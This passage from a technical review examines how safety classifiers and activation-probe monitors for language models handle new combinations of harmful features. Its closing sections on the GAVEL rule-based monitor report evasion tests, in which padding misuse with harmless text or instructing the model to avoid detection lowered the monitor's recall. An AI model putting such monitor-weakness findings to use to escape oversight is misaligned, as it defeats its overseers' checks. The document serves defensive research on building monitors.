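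CLIP does not seem to build its object vectors by any simple rule. The researchers trained small neural networks to predict a scene's CLIP vector from a list of its objects' colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes containing only objects not seen in training. Once training covered more than 30% of the objects, the predicted vectors identified the right concepts over 80% of the time. However, the predicted vectors for CLIP's image encoder never identified the right objects more than 20% of the time. Decision-tree methods gave similar results, so the failure isn't specific to the type of network used.

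But models of this kind can learn to bind features. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of transformers from scratch on synthetic scenes with up to two objects. With 400 possible objects, the models needed to see about half of them before they reliably recognised unseen ones. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest test, with 125,000 objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects seen in training rose from 30% to 40%.

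These successful models combined features by multiplication as well as addition, which helps distinguish different pairings of the same features. For example, let red be 1, blue 2, square 4 and circle 5. Adding all four numbers gives 12 however the colours and shapes are paired. Multiplying within each object and then adding gives (1 × 4) + (2 × 5) = 14 for a red square and a blue circle, but (2 × 4) + (1 × 5) = 13 for a blue square and a red circle.

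The researchers tried to predict the models' vectors with additive and multiplicative formulas. Purely additive formulas recovered the concepts but failed on the objects, while formulas with an added product term recovered both. Across about 500 trained models, those that recognised unseen objects best also fitted the multiplicative formula best. On CLIP and DINOv2, the same formula recovered the concepts but almost none of the objects. All these scenes were synthetic, and the link between multiplication and generalisation is again a correlation.

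This result is compatible with the theorem on linear factorisation, which concerns recognising each feature, not how features relate to one another. The successful formulas kept the additive terms and added products. A detector could label threats and payment demands separately using only the additive terms, but it would also need binding to detect extortion.

### Giving each feature its own encoder

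One way to stop features from interfering is to train a separate network for each. This did well in the tests by Camposampiero and colleagues, but it multiplies the size of the model. Their Attribute Invariant Networks separate only the beginning and the end:

1. A small encoder for each attribute processes the input. In the experiments, it was a single convolutional layer.
2. One large shared network processes each encoder's output separately.
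3. A small classifier for each attribute gives the answer.

During training, an error on shape changes the shape encoder but not the colour encoder. The shared network still learns from errors on every attribute.

The table shows how often each design got every attribute right on unseen combinations, for four of the six datasets. All three designs are based on ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

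| | One ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate network per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| Extra parameters | none | 6.4% to 16% | 300% to 600% |

Attribute Invariant Networks beat the ordinary network by an average of 23.4 points across all six datasets. They matched fully separate networks on CLEVR but did much worse than them on MPI3D and I-RAVEN.

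The design takes more compute to run than its parameter count suggests. The shared network processes each attribute's input separately, so a monitor with 23 features would need 23 passes through it for every message. These experiments had three to six attributes. Like CRM, the method needs every training example labelled for every attribute.

Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that neither design guarantees independent features. A separate threat encoder still receives any talk of money in the message, and if no training examples contain both a threat and talk of money, it can still learn to treat talk of money as evidence against a threat.

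### Making a pretrained model's features perpendicular

Retraining a large model with separate encoders is expensive, so developers might prefer to adjust their existing model. *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-stage method for models that have to recognise classes, such as kinds of animal, in several domains, such as photographs and sketches.

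In the first stage, the pretrained model stays fixed while two linear classifiers learn to predict the class and the domain from its vectors. A constraint keeps each classifier's directions perpendicular to the other's. In the second stage, the classifiers stay fixed and the model learns to produce vectors that work well with them.

Wang and colleagues prove that if the second stage fully succeeds, each training example's vector is the sum of a class part and a domain part, which lie in perpendicular subspaces. The proof assumes the vectors can be adjusted freely, which ignores the limits of a real network. It also doesn't cover unseen combinations, and the researchers point out that the vectors of these may not follow the same structure.

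The researchers tested the method on four image collections. The table shows results for CLIP on combinations of class and domain that were absent from the fine-tuning data. "Averaged" means they averaged the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, a common way to make fine-tuned models more robust.

| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, averaged | Feature alignment | Feature alignment, averaged |
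|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome, everyday objects | 51.0% | 52.5% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| DomainNet, objects in six styles | 7.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 9.2% |
| iWildCam, wildlife cameras | 16.5% | 13.7% | 18.3% | 19.7% |
| FMoW, satellite images (worst region) | 38.7% | 40.6% | 41.6% | 36.6% |

The gains from feature alignment are modest. It gives no gain on DomainNet before averaging, and its gain on FMoW disappears after averaging. Simply balancing the domains during training scored 41.8% on FMoW, about the same as feature alignment without averaging.

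The DINOv2 results also raise doubts about whether perpendicular directions caused the improvement. On iWildCam, feature alignment raised DINOv2's accuracy on unseen combinations from 14.4% to 22.8%. But a simpler method, which trained an ordinary classifier first and then the whole model, reached 23.1% without domain labels or an orthogonality constraint.

Scores on DomainNet were 82.0% for familiar combinations and 7.5% for withheld ones. This gap reflects difficulty as well as novelty, because the researchers withheld the 20% of combinations on which CLIP had done worst before fine-tuning.

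The method needs domain labels as well as class labels, but only a few domain labels. On OfficeHome, using only 10% of the domain labels lowered accuracy on unseen combinations from 54.3% to 53.4%. When CLIP predicted all the domain labels, accuracy was 52.0%, still slightly above ordinary fine-tuning.

For a guard model, the class could be the kind of harm and the domain could be the language. This use is more promising than separating threats from payment demands because language labels are easy to produce automatically. However, Wang and colleagues tested the method only on images, and it can't make up for a model that understands little of a language.

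### Guarantees for models that generate images

Stronger guarantees exist for models that know how the parts of an input fit together. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (2023), consider a model that draws a picture from a description of its parts. For two simple shapes, the process has the form:

picture = C(φ₁(z₁), φ₂(z₂))

The function φ₁ draws the first shape from its properties z₁, φ₂ draws the second, and C lays one drawing over the other. The researchers prove that a model which draws the training pictures correctly will also draw every new combination correctly if:

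- the model has the same structure and uses the correct rule C;
- every version of each shape appears somewhere in training;
- the training pictures vary enough to show the whole of each shape, even if one often covers part of the other;
- the functions are smooth, and the model's drawings of the separate parts match the true ones for at least one training picture.

The third condition fails if, for example, the shape in front always hides the same part of the shape behind it, because the model then cannot learn what the hidden part looks like. In the researchers' experiments, the model generalised without anyone supplying the matching picture in the fourth condition.

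The theorem covers drawing a picture from known properties, but a detector has to infer the properties from the input. The main obstacle to applying the theorem to text is the rule C. Laying one drawing over another is a simple operation on pixels, but no comparably simple rule combines a threat and a payment demand into an extortion message.

### What this means for language-model monitors

The orthogonality measurements and the tests of both separation methods used vision models. The binding study included CLIP's text encoder and transformers trained on synthetic symbols, but no large language model. None of this work measured whether features such as threats and payment demands have additive, perpendicular vectors in the language-model activations that a safety monitor reads.

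There is some indirect evidence on whether classifiers represent features separately. Both of the 2026 studies cite work that found linear directions for individual concepts in language models. A linear direction for threats can be used to build a probe, but the probe's score might still change when a payment demand is added. Park and colleagues trained an interaction probe on LlavaGuard's activations for image-text pairs. What remained after their subtraction still helped to identify implicit toxicity, which suggests that the activations are not purely additive.

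Binding may work differently in language models. Uselis and colleagues describe earlier studies in which language models linked related tokens through shared internal tags, called binding IDs. A monitor that reads each token's activations could in principle use these tags, but one that averages over all tokens might lose them. If a tag is simply a vector added to each token's activations, the average stays the same when two features swap partners.

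Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and Shastry say in *When Does Composition Compose?* that they can certify how well a model will handle new combinations using only data on single features, and report an audit of two language models. Any such certificate, like CRM, must rely on an assumption about how features combine.

A developer with access to the activations can check a monitor directly by using the matched messages from a four-cell test. The calculation needs only the threat probe's average score in each cell, before any conversion to a probability:

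| Messages | Average threat score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Threat only | 1.0 |
| Payment demand only | −0.2 |
| Both | 0.4 |

In an invented example, adding a payment demand to a threat lowers the score by 0.6, from 1.0 to 0.4. Adding one to an ordinary message lowers it by only 0.2, from 0 to −0.2. Overlapping vectors therefore account for 0.2 of the drop in the threat's score, and an interaction between the two features accounts for the other 0.4.

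The developer can remove the overlap by using only single-feature messages to change the probe's direction, but correcting the interaction requires messages that contain both features.

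## What a probe can compute from those features

Even if a model represents threats and payment demands with additive, perpendicular vectors, a probe still has to turn the two features into one verdict. Let a be 1 if a message contains a threat and 0 if it doesn't, and let b do the same for a payment demand. The four cells are then the corners of a square: (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). A linear probe computes the score

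s = w₁a + w₂b + c

and flags the message if s is above zero. This amounts to drawing a straight line across the square and flagging everything on one side of it.

A straight line can separate extortion from the other cases. The score a + b − 1.5 is positive at (1,1) and negative at the other three corners, so it computes an AND. A straight line also works for the quoted slur, where a stands for the slur and b for its condemnation. The score a − b − 0.5 is positive only when the text contains the slur and doesn't condemn it.

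No linear probe can compute exclusive-or (XOR), which flags inputs that have exactly one of the two features. To leave (0,0) and (1,1) unflagged, the probe must satisfy c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. To flag (1,0) and (0,1), it must satisfy w₁ + c > 0 and w₂ + c > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, contradicting the first sum. Equivalently, the interaction contrast of a linear score is always zero, but XOR requires a negative one.

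### Removing cells

A linear probe can express AND, but training won't necessarily find it. The table shows the widest-margin boundary for extortion when some cells are missing from the training data.

| Cells in training | Boundary | Verdict on the missing cells |
|---|---|---|
| All four | a + b = 1.5 | |
| All except ordinary messages | a + b = 1.5 | correct |
| All except bare threats | a = 0.5 | flags bare threats |
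| All except bare payment demands | b = 0.5 | flags bare payment demands |
| Only ordinary messages and extortion | a + b = 1 | bare threats and bare payment demands lie on the boundary |

When bare threats are missing, the two kinds of safe message are at (0,0) and (0,1), and extortion is at (1,1). Both safe points have a = 0, so the separating line with the widest margin is a = 0.5. Its margin is 0.5, compared with 0.35 for the correct line, a + b = 1.5. This probe ignores payment demands and flags the wronged colleague who threatens to tell an employer.

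If the training data contain only ordinary messages and extortion, a bare threat and a bare payment demand each score exactly zero. In practice, small differences in wording and the lengths of the feature vectors would then determine whether the probe flags them. If the model's vector for a payment demand is twice as long as its vector for a threat, the widest-margin boundary moves so that the probe flags every bare payment demand and no bare threats. The developer would still see perfect accuracy on both kinds of training message.

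Removing the ordinary messages, by contrast, does not move the boundary in this idealised case. The single-feature messages determine its position, which is a geometric reason to include them as safe examples.

### Why a new combination gets a sum

Real activations may have more than the square's two coordinates. Some direction in them might respond only when a threat and a payment demand occur together, adding a third coordinate equal to the product ab. A linear probe can then compute exclusive-or as a + b − 2ab − 0.5. With such a coordinate for every combination, a linear probe can fit any labels on the training cells. How it will classify a cell absent from the training data is less obvious.

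Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, worked this out for kernel models, meaning models in which the representation stays fixed and only a linear readout is trained. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar the representations of two inputs are, and the model's output is a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples:

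f(x) = Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

The theory assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many feature values they share. Extortion is then equally similar to a bare threat and a bare payment demand. A very wide network with random weights preserves this property, so the theory also covers readouts trained on top of one.

With two features, the output on a training example has three parts:

f(x) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

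The last part is specific to the combination and lets the model fit whatever label the combination has. If the combination was absent from training, this part drops out, leaving f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂). With three features, the model can also use any pair that appeared in training. For example, a detector trained on extortion in English, and on bare threats and bare payment demands in Polish, can reuse its learned value for "threat with payment demand" in Polish. This fits the finding of Camposampiero and colleagues that accuracy mostly rose when test inputs shared more feature values with the training data.

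Such a model cannot learn some tasks, however long it trains. Lippl and Stachenfeld give the example of learning which items are equivalent. Someone who knows that A matches B and B matches C can infer that A matches C, but adding a value for A to a value for C cannot express whether the two match. A sum can still express AND, as the four points show.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

Even when a sum would give the right answer, the model may learn the wrong sum. Lippl and Stachenfeld describe two ways this happens.

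In a memorisation leak, the model learns the correct rule but stores part of each training answer in the value for the specific combination. Gradient descent tends to spread the work over all the available weights, and the share it gives to f₁₂ is lost on new combinations. Their example is addition. Each input is a pair of symbols that stand for numbers from −4 to 4, and the model has to learn their sum. Training includes only pairs in which at least one symbol stands for 0. The model fits these perfectly and then underestimates every other sum by the same factor m:

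m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)

Here p is the number of symbols that the model has seen paired with every other symbol, which is 1 in this example. S measures how strongly the representation encodes each single symbol. It is 0.5 if the representation encodes only single symbols, and lower if it also encodes specific pairs. With S = 0.4, m is 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67, so a pair that should add up to 6 gets a 4. A detector that added up severity in this way and flagged anything above 5 would miss that pair. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89, so more varied combinations help here too.

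The leak disappears when S = 0.5, because the representation is then purely additive. At the other extreme, a very deep network with random weights and the common ReLU activation function encodes almost only whole combinations. A readout trained on it works like a look-up table, so it can't classify combinations that were missing from its training data.

Shortcut bias arises when a simple cue fits most of the training data. Suppose the correct verdict depends on threats in private messages and on slurs in public posts, and no training text contains a slur without a threat. The table gives the correct verdicts for the remaining combinations.

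| Text | Private message | Public post |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and slur | unsafe | unsafe |
| Threat only | unsafe | safe |
| Neither | safe | safe |
| Slur only (missing from training) | safe | unsafe |

If the first three rows are equally common, a model that calls every private message unsafe and every public post safe is right two thirds of the time. It can memorise the exceptions, but it is wrong on the missing row whether or not it does.

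Lippl and Stachenfeld used an abstract version of this task, with six values for each of the two features. In their simulations, each kernel model got all or none of the withheld combinations right. The outcome depended on details such as the number of layers and the activation function. When they withheld fewer combinations, so that the shortcut fitted only 9/16 of the training data, a much wider range of models succeeded.

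The researchers then trained ordinary image networks, without fixing the representation, on inputs made by joining several pictures. The networks underestimated new sums roughly in proportion, as the theory predicts, and larger training sets reduced the error. In the context task, all three types of network did worse than chance when the whole block of combinations was missing and better than chance when only part of it was. The researchers tested only small vision models, not language models. But fine-tuning can behave much like a kernel model under some conditions, so the theory may well apply to some safety detectors.

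### Adding products to the probe

If a linear probe can't compute a verdict, the simplest extension is to let it multiply activations together. A quadratic, or degree-2, probe on an activation vector h has the form

s(h) = w₀ + w·h + hᵀWh

where the matrix W holds a weight for every product of two activations. For the two features of the square, this becomes

s = c + w₁a + w₂b + w₁₂ab

and the weight w₁₂ is exactly the interaction contrast. A degree-3 probe adds products of three activations, and so on.

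The number of products grows quickly. A model with 5,120 activations per token has about 13 million pairs, far more than most safety datasets could support. The usual remedy is a low-rank form:

s(h) = w₀ + w·h + Σ αᵣ (uᵣ·h + pᵣ)(vᵣ·h + qᵣ)

Each of the R terms in the sum multiplies two linear scores, where R is the rank. At rank 1, the probe could multiply a threat score by a payment score, and it would need only about 15,000 parameters.

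Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, give a theoretical reason for choosing polynomials over other curved boundaries. Two models with identical outputs can have different activations in their final layer, because one set may be a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other. They prove that if a family of probes has limited capacity and can express the same verdicts after any such change, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Low-rank quadratic probes can also express the same verdicts after the change if they keep their linear terms, but probes restricted to a short list of individual products can't. When Lee and Kondor changed the coordinates, a probe fixed to its 50 most useful products became much worse than always guessing the average.

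A linear probe scored 50.1% on the exclusive-or of two synthetic features hidden in a 64-dimensional space, and a full quadratic probe scored 100%. A second experiment used real activations from the Pythia language models. Linear probes detected grammatical properties such as number and tense, and a second classifier, trained afterwards, combined their scores. The table shows results for Pythia-410M as AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

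| Target | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and verb agree in number | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |
| Exactly one of agreement and past tense | 0.614 | 0.672 | 0.803 |
| A word is a noun, singular and a subject | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

Agreement has the structure of exclusive-or, since the two words agree if both are singular or both plural. The linear classifier does badly on it. The bottom row is a three-way AND, on which the linear classifier is already close to the maximum score. Adding products of three scores improved results by at most 0.1 points on such targets.

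The full quadratic classifier did worse than the rank-1 version on agreement because it overfitted. It had 1,830 features for 4,000 training pairs, and its training score was at least 0.995. Combining the probes' scores also worked better than multiplying the raw activations of the two words, which gave 0.723 on agreement. For a monitor, this suggests training a separate probe for each feature, then adding products of the probes' scores.

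### When a product term makes things worse

All the combinations in those tests occurred in training. If one is missing, a product term can do harm, even to a detector that only has to recognise one feature. Take a threat detector trained on ordinary messages, bare threats and bare payment demands. Developers often centre activations around zero before training a probe, so let each feature be +1 when present and −1 when absent. Training then gives these widest-margin scores:

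| Message | a | b | ab | Linear probe | Quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Threat only | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Payment demand only | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Both (missing from training) | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.33 |

The linear probe learns s = a, and the quadratic probe learns s = (2a − b − ab − 1) / 3. Both fit the training data perfectly, but only the linear probe catches the threat in the extortion message. In the training data, ab is low for both bare threats and bare payment demands, so a low value doesn't show whether there is a threat. A high value occurs only in ordinary messages, so the quadratic probe learns a negative weight for ab. Extortion also has a high ab, so this weight lowers its score.

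This is an extreme memorisation leak, because the product counts for as much as either feature. If the developer halves the scale of the product, the score on extortion rises to +0.33. That is enough to catch it, but leaves less room for noise than the linear probe does. Adding examples of extortion to the training data would fix the problem at any scale.

### Prompt risk and refusal

Lee and Kondor also tried a quadratic combination on the safety task of detecting a chatbot's policy errors, which are answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. This is an exclusive-or, because the response is an error if exactly one of "the prompt is harmful" and "the chatbot refuses" is true.

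They gave Qwen-2.5-7B 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, each under two sets of instructions, one strict about safety and one asking only for helpfulness. This produced 2,000 responses. One linear probe scored risk from the prompt activations, and another scored refusal from the response activations. A third classifier combined the two scores. The table shows results on 600 held-out responses.

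| Classifier | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Risk probe alone, on risk | 0.999 | |
| Refusal probe alone, on refusal | 0.992 | |
| Linear combination, on policy errors | 0.906 AUROC | 0.863 to 0.946 |
| Full quadratic combination, on policy errors | 0.974 AUROC | 0.956 to 0.988 |
| Rank-1 quadratic combination, on policy errors | 0.976 AUROC | 0.959 to 0.989 |

Since both probes are nearly perfect, the linear combination loses accuracy in combining the scores and not in recognising the features.

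An AUROC of 0.906 is surprisingly high for a task that a linear classifier can't do. With perfect features and equal numbers of all four combinations of prompt and response, a linear classifier would score 0.5. The score is probably higher because one kind of error was much more common than the other. A classifier that subtracts the refusal score from the risk score ranks answers to harmful prompts at the top, correct responses in the middle and refusals of harmless prompts at the bottom. It would score about 0.906 if 9% of the errors were refusals of harmless prompts, and it would miss all of those. A single AUROC doesn't show this, so a developer should check the two kinds of error separately.

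The experiment doesn't test compositional shift, because Lee and Kondor didn't withhold any combination of risk and refusal from training. Detecting extortion also doesn't require exclusive-or. A developer could also avoid the quadratic term here by training two linear classifiers, one for harmful prompts that get an answer and one for harmless prompts that get a refusal, since each is an AND with one feature negated.

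### Truncated polynomial classifiers

The largest test of polynomial probes on safety data comes from Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*. Their truncated polynomial classifier averages a language model's activations over all the tokens in a prompt, giving a vector z, and computes

s(z) = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each term projects z onto one direction, raises the result to the power k and multiplies it by a weight. Squares are enough to produce products, because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4.

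Training starts with an ordinary linear probe, then adds terms one degree at a time while keeping the earlier terms fixed, so the classifier still works if evaluation stops early. A monitor can save computation by evaluating the higher-degree terms only when the lower ones give an uncertain result. This shortcut can fail on new combinations of features. If the linear probe assigns high confidence to an extortion message being safe, the monitor never evaluates the terms that might correct the error.

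Oldfield and colleagues trained the classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them written to evade detection. It has 86,800 training examples and 1,700 test examples. The table shows test-set F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The bilinear probe is a quadratic probe built from sums of squares.

| Model whose activations the probe reads | Linear | Bilinear | Small neural network | Truncated polynomial |
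|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe on all four models, but by less than one point on average and by only 0.04 on Qwen3. The figures are averages over five training runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in training but not of which prompts happen to be in the test set.

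Scores differ much more between datasets than between probes. On prompts held back from the training set, the Qwen3 probes scored 95.77 (linear) and 97.62 (polynomial). Both fell by at least ten points on the official test set, and the polynomial probe's lead of almost two points disappeared.

The polynomial improved accuracy far more than average on some categories of harm. On one layer of Gemma 3, it was almost ten points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for individuals' private information, and on stereotypes and discrimination. Interactions between features could plausibly matter in these categories, since asking for an address is harmless or harmful depending on whose it is and why. But Oldfield and colleagues didn't label the features within each prompt, so the gain could equally come from a better fit to each category as a whole.

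They also tried the Gemma 3 probes on other datasets. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, F1 rose from 46.3 with the linear probe to 57.7 with the polynomial probe, mostly because of fewer false alarms. This is encouraging evidence about new data, although the datasets also differ in what they count as harmful. None of the tests withheld a known combination of features, so they don't show whether polynomial probes make more or fewer errors on unseen combinations.

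Rank 1 often failed to improve on the linear probe here, although it was the best choice for subject–verb agreement. Lee and Kondor's rank-1 term multiplies two separate scores, whereas the one used here can only raise a single projection to a power. This version also has to find useful directions among thousands of raw activations, instead of starting from the scores of trained probes.

Nor can a polynomial recover information that averaging over tokens has removed, such as which features belong together.

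### Truth probes on compound statements

Research on truthfulness tests more directly whether a linear probe can transfer from simple inputs to compound ones. Many language models have a "truth direction", a direction in their activations that separates true statements from false ones.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on single statements about six topics, such as cities and chemical symbols. The training data included negated statements but no compound ones. They then tested the probes on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", using Llama-3.1-8B. Every probe transferred to both types on every topic, but they set a low threshold for success, an AUROC above 0.5. "Or" was harder than "and" on three topics. The training data covered all the facts in the test, so only the way of joining them was new.

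Probes handled negation less reliably. Bao and colleagues trained probes only on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four with Llama-3.1-8B and all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that the layer matters too. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers, and at layer 25 the probes transferred well to both negated statements and statements joined by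 "and".

Let a be 1 if the city is in the country named, and let b be 1 if the sentence contains "not". The sentence is true when exactly one of a and b is 1, so its truth is their exclusive-or. A probe that had learned only a would be right on every affirmative sentence and wrong on every negated one, which helps to explain the reversal. By the middle layers, the model seems to have computed the exclusive-or, and a linear probe can read it. A developer whose linear probe fails on a combination could therefore try a later layer before adding products of features.

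Even at layer 25, the same probes did much worse on statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. A probe trained on these statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, so the layer contained some information about their truth, but not along the direction that worked for simple facts.

Probes' success with "and" statements doesn't show that they can detect extortion. A compound statement is true or false, just as its parts are, and it is useful for the language model to compute whether the whole sentence is true. Joining two true statements with "and" or "or" always gives a true statement, whereas two harmless features can combine into a harmful message. The closest safety equivalent of a false "and" statement is a long message with one plainly harmful sentence, because one false or harmful part is enough to make the whole false or harmful.

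A probe trained only on threats alone and payment demands alone, all labelled safe, learns no direction for harm that it could apply to the combination. A probe trained on other kinds of harm might do better, since the language model's training data presumably included enough text about extortion for the model to represent it as a separate concept. The model is less likely to represent a combination this way if only the developer's policy forbids it.

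## Combining separate detectors with explicit rules

A developer can catch extortion messages without training anything on them. One detector identifies threats, another identifies payment demands, and a written rule flags any message that triggers both. The rule specifies that the combination is harmful, which examples with only a threat, only a payment demand, or neither can't show. The developer can change the policy by editing the rule, and a moderator can see which features triggered it. However, the rule works only if every detector in it does, so each added feature brings another chance of a miss.

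### Terms, thresholds and time windows

Suppose a policy forbids messages that contain a threat, a payment demand and a deadline, and a rule flags a message only when separate detectors find all three. If each detector has a recall of 0.9, the misses are independent and the features don't interfere with one another, the rule catches 0.9³ = 73% of the forbidden messages. If the misses are dependent, the figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. With independent misses, a rule requiring two features would catch 81%, and one requiring five would catch 59%.

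For the three-term rule to reach 90% recall, each detector would need a recall of about 96.5%. The developer can achieve this by lowering the detectors' thresholds, but each detector will then also fire more often on messages that lack its feature. The table gives the share of messages that the rule flags, assuming each detector's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 10%.

| Features in the message | Higher thresholds | Lower thresholds |
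|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Two | 4.1% | 9.3% |
| All three | 72.9% | 89.9% |

Adding terms to a rule greatly reduces false alarms on ordinary messages, because three detectors rarely err at once. It helps much less when a message already has two of the three features, because a single error is then enough to trigger the rule. A developer who measures false alarms only on ordinary chat will therefore underestimate how often the rule wrongly flags such messages.

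Rules that use "or" and "not" add their own errors. If any of eight features can satisfy an "or" term, and each detector independently fires wrongly on 5% of messages, the term is satisfied by accident 34% of the time. In a rule like "slur and not condemnation", the condemnation detector causes a false alarm when it misses a condemnation and lets a slur through when it fires wrongly.

In a conversation, the developer also has to decide how far apart the features may be. If a detector fires wrongly on one short segment in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm over 300 segments, compared with 3% if the rule covers only the last 30. But the shorter window misses an extortionist who makes the threat early and asks for money much later. A long window also gives a weak detector more opportunities to find a feature that recurs. If it recognises half of all threatening segments,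 it will catch at least one out of five 97% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, so both effects are probably smaller.

### How GAVEL works

*GAVEL*, the monitor with 23 features, is the most developed example of this approach for language models. Rozenfeld and colleagues borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where defenders share written rules for recognising attacks. Seven of the features are instructions to the user, such as to click on something or send money. Three are tasks, such as creating content, six are behaviours, such as making threats or posing as a human, and seven are topics, such as taxation. The monitor works like this:

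1. For each feature, GPT-4.1 writes about 300 short texts.
2. The language model under supervision revises each text, with an instruction to think about the feature as it does so. The researchers record its activations while it writes.
3. A small recurrent network learns to read these activations, five tokens at a time, and gives a separate probability for each of the 23 features.
4. In use, a presence vector records which features have crossed their thresholds at any point in the window. In most of the experiments, the window is the whole conversation.
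5. Boolean rules read the presence vector and trigger a response, such as stopping the model.

The monitor adds less than 1% to the time the model takes to write each token. Its detection rate depends heavily on which activations it uses. In one test, it caught every racist dialogue when it used the outputs of the attention layers, but only 31% when it used the model's hidden states.

The paper has nine rules, of which these are five:

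| Misuse | Rule |
|---|---|
| Tax scam | threat AND taxation |
| Phishing | creates content AND (tells the user to click OR tells the user to provide something OR personal information) |
| Election propaganda | creates content AND electoral politics |
| Racist content | creates content AND ethnic or racial identity AND (threat OR hate speech) |
| Online shopping scam | personal information AND payment tools AND (any of the seven instructions) |

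Each training text has only one label, so it also serves as a negative example for the other 22 features. The network could therefore learn to treat one feature as evidence against another, as the classifiers for blond hair did.

The presence vector avoids much of this problem. If a scammer's script mentions the tax office in one sentence and threatens arrest in the next, the rule will fire even if the network never recognises both features in the same words. Features overlapped in 54% of the detected malicious dialogues, but the rule may not have needed the overlap to catch them. The rules caught the other 46% from features that the network recognised at different points. An appendix, however, gives the 54% as a share of all the dialogues evaluated, which would include harmless ones.

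### GAVEL against other detectors

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested the monitor on Mistral-7B with nine kinds of misuse. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 misuse dialogues and 500 harmless dialogues on closely related topics, and GPT-5 checked them. The researchers used 50 of the misuse dialogues for each kind to set the thresholds. The table shows averages over the nine kinds.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | False alarms on related harmless dialogues |
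|---|---|---|
| *GAVEL* | 0.96 | under 1% |
| Classifier trained on activations from each kind of misuse | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.87 | 3% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0.69 | under 1% |

The paper lists a balanced accuracy of 0.93 for Llama Guard 4, but this seems to be ordinary accuracy, which depends mostly on the harmless dialogues because there are more of them. For dialogues that encourage delusions, for example, the published figures are consistent only if the guard model detected about a quarter of the misuse. The table therefore uses 0.87, which the paper lists as the area under the curve, because it matches the balanced accuracy implied by the paper's other figures.

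The guard models' scores also reflect differences in policy. OpenAI's tool scored no better than chance on election propaganda and all three kinds of scam, but developers of a general moderation tool have no particular reason to forbid writing about elections.

The activation classifier is the fairest comparison, because it reads activations from the same model and learns each kind of misuse as a whole. It flagged 35% of the harmless dialogues related to phishing and 12% of those related to elections. However, it trained on 9,000 misuse dialogues and no harmless ones, so it had no examples showing that a single feature on its own is safe.

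Another method in the comparison, Legilimens, did train on 9,000 harmless dialogues. It flagged none of the ordinary conversations but 70% of the harmless ones on related topics. A classifier would behave this way if its harmless examples were mostly ordinary chat, because it could then classify the training data correctly by topic alone. Legilimens was also run on a different language model, Llama 2, so its score isn't directly comparable. Neither result shows how a learned classifier would perform if it were trained on matched single-feature examples, which a careful developer would include.

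When given the text of each dialogue and the definitions behind the rules, GPT-4 caught 94% of the misuse on average, the same as *GAVEL*. On elections, the definitions raised GPT-4's recall from 66% to 85%, but also raised its false alarms from zero to 30%.

When the researchers padded the misuse with harmless text, *GAVEL*'s monitor caught at least 86% of every kind of misuse, while GPT-4 caught between 0% and 55%, depending on the kind. Padding can't easily defeat a rule that only has to detect each feature once. An instruction to avoid detection was more effective against the tax-scam rule, reducing its recall from 86% to 71%, while GPT-4 caught 91% of those dialogues.

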